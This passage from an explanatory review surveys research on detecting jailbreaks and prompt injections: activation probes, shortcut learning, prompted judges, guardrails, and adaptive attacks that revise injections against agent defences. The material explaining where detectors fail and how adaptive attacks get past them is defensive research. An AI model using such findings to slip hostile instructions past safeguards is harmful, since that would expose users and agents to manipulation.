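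Some of the gap may come from how Fomin combined the scores. The held-out figure pools the outputs of 17 different probes, and if one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. But pooling cannot explain the whole gap, because the ROC AUC still ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 within single datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts.

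Results also varied within one type of attack. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, two collections made up mainly of direct harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a collection of injections in tool outputs, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A developer could not have predicted these differences from cross-validation, where every probe scored above 0.99.

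Fomin then left whole categories of attack out of the training data. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, but accuracy fell by one point on jailbreaks and by less than one on hidden injections. For those two categories, training on other datasets of the same type had apparently helped little. But several mixed datasets that also contain jailbreaks seem to have stayed in the training data, so the detector may still have seen similar attacks.

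### Learning where a prompt came from

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A detector can label every prompt in these datasets correctly just by recognizing which dataset it came from. For example, every password-extraction prompt includes the same instruction telling an assistant to keep a certain password secret. A probe could learn to associate this instruction with attacks, without using the user's request at all. Accuracy on this dataset was 99.5% when the probe had been trained on prompts from the same source and 79.4% when it had not.

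Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, using the model's internal features. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This shows that information about the dataset is available to an attack detector, but not that the detector uses it.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly what such probes respond to. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, then had GPT-4o make the harmful questions innocent without changing their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified only 20.6% of the innocent versions of AdvBench, but 96.0% after GPT-4o rephrased them. The probe had evidently learned the form of the questions more than their content.

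These probes also transferred worse than Fomin's. One that scored 99.5% on familiar data caught 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench, compared with 90.8% and 42.8% for Fomin's probe on the same language model. The experiments differ in other ways, but training on many sources instead of one probably explains much of the gap. A training set of twenty examples of a new jailbreak, all from one forum, is closer to the one-source case.

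Models can also learn to use a text's position as a shortcut. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. In their training data, the injected instruction often comes late in the prompt. Given two harmless exam questions in one prompt, one of the fine-tuned Llama 3 models refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original model refused 0.5% and 4%.

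### The retention score

Fomin also tried to identify which features a detector uses as shortcuts. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one can be involved in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play or garbled text. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a typical token.

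A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight w. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset i in turn, which gives a new weight w₍₋ᵢ₎, and defined a feature's retention as the lowest ratio of new weight to full weight:

r = minimum over all datasets i of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 when the probe is trained on all the datasets. Its weight is 0.76 without one dataset, 0.72 without another and 0.1 without a third. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.125, so its retention is the lowest of these, 0.125. Nearly all of the feature's apparent value came from the third dataset. A negative ratio would mean that the feature had switched from indicating an attack to indicating a harmless prompt, or the reverse.

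Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. For Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts. A developer who compared only those rates would have mistaken the six shortcuts for good features.

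A feature with a low score is not necessarily misleading, though. If only one dataset contains attempts to extract a password, a feature that represents such attempts will lose weight when that dataset is missing, even though it reflects a real attack. The password dataset accounts for six of the shortcuts, so some of those six may also reflect real attacks.

Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe changed the average ROC AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry much the same information.

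### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, which changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Several gave some datasets or categories more weight in training. Another trained the detector to keep a second classifier from identifying which dataset an input came from. This raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average but lowered it on some datasets. Deleting Gemma's shortcut features gave the best result.

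The remedy with the worst result, tested by Fomin, was to remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a collection of email injections but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so removing the former also makes attacks harder to detect.

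Changing the type of classifier has not solved the problem so far. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares a trained classifier with a method that matches each prompt to typical representations of harmful and harmless text. Across 12 pairs of training and test datasets, the matching method was 1.6 points more accurate on average but did better on only eight pairs.

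### Shortcuts from four demonstrations

All the detectors so far learned their shortcuts through training, but models can also learn them from demonstrations, as in the fruit puzzles. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave older open models four demonstrations each. They added an irrelevant sentence to the demonstrations with one label, then added the same sentence to test texts with the other label. The largest model, OPT-13B, fell from 80% to 48% accuracy at classifying posts as offensive or acceptable.

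In checks on reviews, adding the sentence only to the demonstrations or only to the test texts changed accuracy by less than five points, so the sentence itself was not the problem. In a test with eight demonstrations, accuracy dropped sharply when just one of them contained the sentence.

A maintainer can easily create this situation by accident. If the attacks come from a bug report and the harmless messages from a chat log, every attack may have the report's formatting. Taking both kinds of example from the same source would help, as Sangfor does when it disguises harmless requests in the same way as harmful ones. A maintainer with even a small collection can also run a rough version of Fomin's test. If three customers have reported an attack, the maintainer can build the filter from two customers' examples and test it on the third's.

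### Judges and guardrails at the same false positive rate

Fomin also asked Llama-3.1-8B whether prompts were safe, without training it. The table compares how four versions of this prompted judge and the probe performed on hidden injections.

| Detector | Injections caught (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, basic instruction | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Judge, instruction naming this type of attack | 23.5 | 0.5 |
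| Judge, three examples | 46.0 | 3.5 |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0 | 18.9 |
| Probe, tested on held-out datasets | 68.2 | 3.4 |

Adding three examples quadrupled the share of injections the judge caught but also more than doubled its false positive rate. The judge with examples and the probe are the only two detectors in the table that can be compared fairly, because they flagged nearly the same share of harmless prompts. The probe caught 22 percentage points more of the injections. The table cannot show whether the examples worked better than naming the attack, because those two versions of the judge have very different false positive rates. Fomin treats each version as having one fixed false positive rate. Comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers, as OpenGuardrails does, would have produced a score with an adjustable threshold.

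For the comparisons with guardrails, Fomin set the probe's threshold to flag the same share of harmless prompts as each guardrail. Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier from Meta that detects jailbreaks and injections. Llama Guard 3 is a later version of Llama Guard, which reads its harm categories from the prompt.

| Detector (attacks caught, %) | False positive rate (%) | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden injections | Password extraction |
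|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Judge, basic instruction | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 |

The probe did better than Llama Guard 3 and the judge on everything except plain harmful requests. But at the strictest setting, Prompt Guard 2 did better than the probe on jailbreaks, hidden injections and password extraction. So a service that can tolerate very few false alarms might choose Prompt Guard 2, and one that can tolerate more might choose the probe.

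Prompt Guard's perfect score on password extraction may be misleading. The detector may have reacted to the instruction that all of those prompts share, and the dataset has no harmless prompts with the same instruction to test whether it would wrongly flag them.

The comparison may also favour the guardrails, because Fomin kept each test dataset out of the probe's training data but could not keep it out of the guardrails'. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests how much this could matter. In that paper, the guardrail Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones. The guardrail may have seen some of the public prompts in training, but the new ones were also less explicit and so probably harder.

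Some developers now test similarly to Fomin. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use leave-one-dataset-out testing as one of their checks, apply a single threshold to all 16 benchmarks, and match each competitor's published false positive rate.

### Thresholds and reference examples

A threshold that gives the right false positive rate on one set of harmless prompts may not do so on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several detectors to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real messages to chatbots, depending on the language model it was used with.

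Setting the threshold on real messages instead brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detector then missed almost all attacks of some types. On Llama 3, MTK caught only 0.2% of one type despite a ROC AUC of 0.918, because those attacks scored higher than most harmless messages but still below the threshold.

MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious, so it resembles a filter with a retrieval library. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious references with examples resembling an attack MTK had missed. On Llama 3, this raised detection of that attack from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement did not improve detection of the target attack, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Anyone maintaining such a filter should therefore retest it on old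 attacks after adding examples of a new one.

### A new dataset and an opponent who adapts

Fomin points out that held-out testing does not measure resistance to an attacker. Nobody wrote the held-out prompts to get past the detector being tested, and the same is true of the variants in RapidResponseBench.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, tested both kinds of change. Their detector protects an AI agent by deleting suspicious sentences from what the agent reads. It judges each sentence by its embedding and by how much removing it changes the embedding of the whole text, including the user's request. A language model wrote the training data from a few examples in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. A second benchmark, AgentDyn, contains unfamiliar tools, tasks and attack goals.

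On both benchmarks, the researchers used fixed attacks as well as adaptive ones that a program revised based on the defended agent's responses. The table shows attack success rates against some of the defences, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defence (attack success, %) | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, adaptive | AgentDyn, fixed | AgentDyn, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
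| Prompt Guard 2 | 56.1 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| DataFilter | 12.8 | 33.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| DRIFT | 2.5 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| Liu and colleagues' detector | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 8.6 |

On AgentDojo, PIGuard and the new detector both stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than three times as often against PIGuard as against the new detector. Attack success against the new detector rose from 0 to 3.5% when the benchmark changed, and from 0 to 8.0% when the attacker could adapt. Adaptation therefore had a larger effect than the change of benchmark here, although the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty.

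The adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the fixed ones when there was no defence. Since a real attacker can use whichever works better, the higher of the two success rates is the safer estimate for each defence.

A detector can also stop attacks by deleting so much text that the agent can no longer do its job. Without attacks, the agent completed 65.8% of AgentDojo tasks with no defense, 57.6% with the new detector and 44.5% with PIGuard.

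Liu and colleagues also added reworded injections to the training data. A language model wrote them without feedback from the detector, much as in proliferation. This further lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks, to zero in some AgentDojo settings. It also modestly reduced the number of completed tasks, with a small drop for banking tasks but a large one for tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub.

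*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector that distinguishes between instructions that conflict with the agent's task, instructions that support it, and text without instructions. It uses the attention between the input and the instruction that should take priority. The researchers trained the detector on four fields, such as coding and shopping, tested it on four others, and then swapped the groups. With Qwen3-8B, the better of two versions missed at most 1% of the attacks and raised almost no false alarms.

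GPT-4o had generated the data for all eight fields, however, so the test covered new subjects with data from the same source. When Jia and colleagues tested the detector on an outside benchmark, the same version missed 4% of the conflicting instructions in users' messages and wrongly flagged 3% of the compatible ones. With Mistral 7B, it missed 10%. It still made no mistakes on tool outputs.

They also tried adaptive attacks, revising each one over 50 rounds. The detector missed slightly more of them, but the revised attacks were much less likely to make the model obey. Fifty rounds is not many, and an attacker with more time might find wording that gets past the detector and still works.
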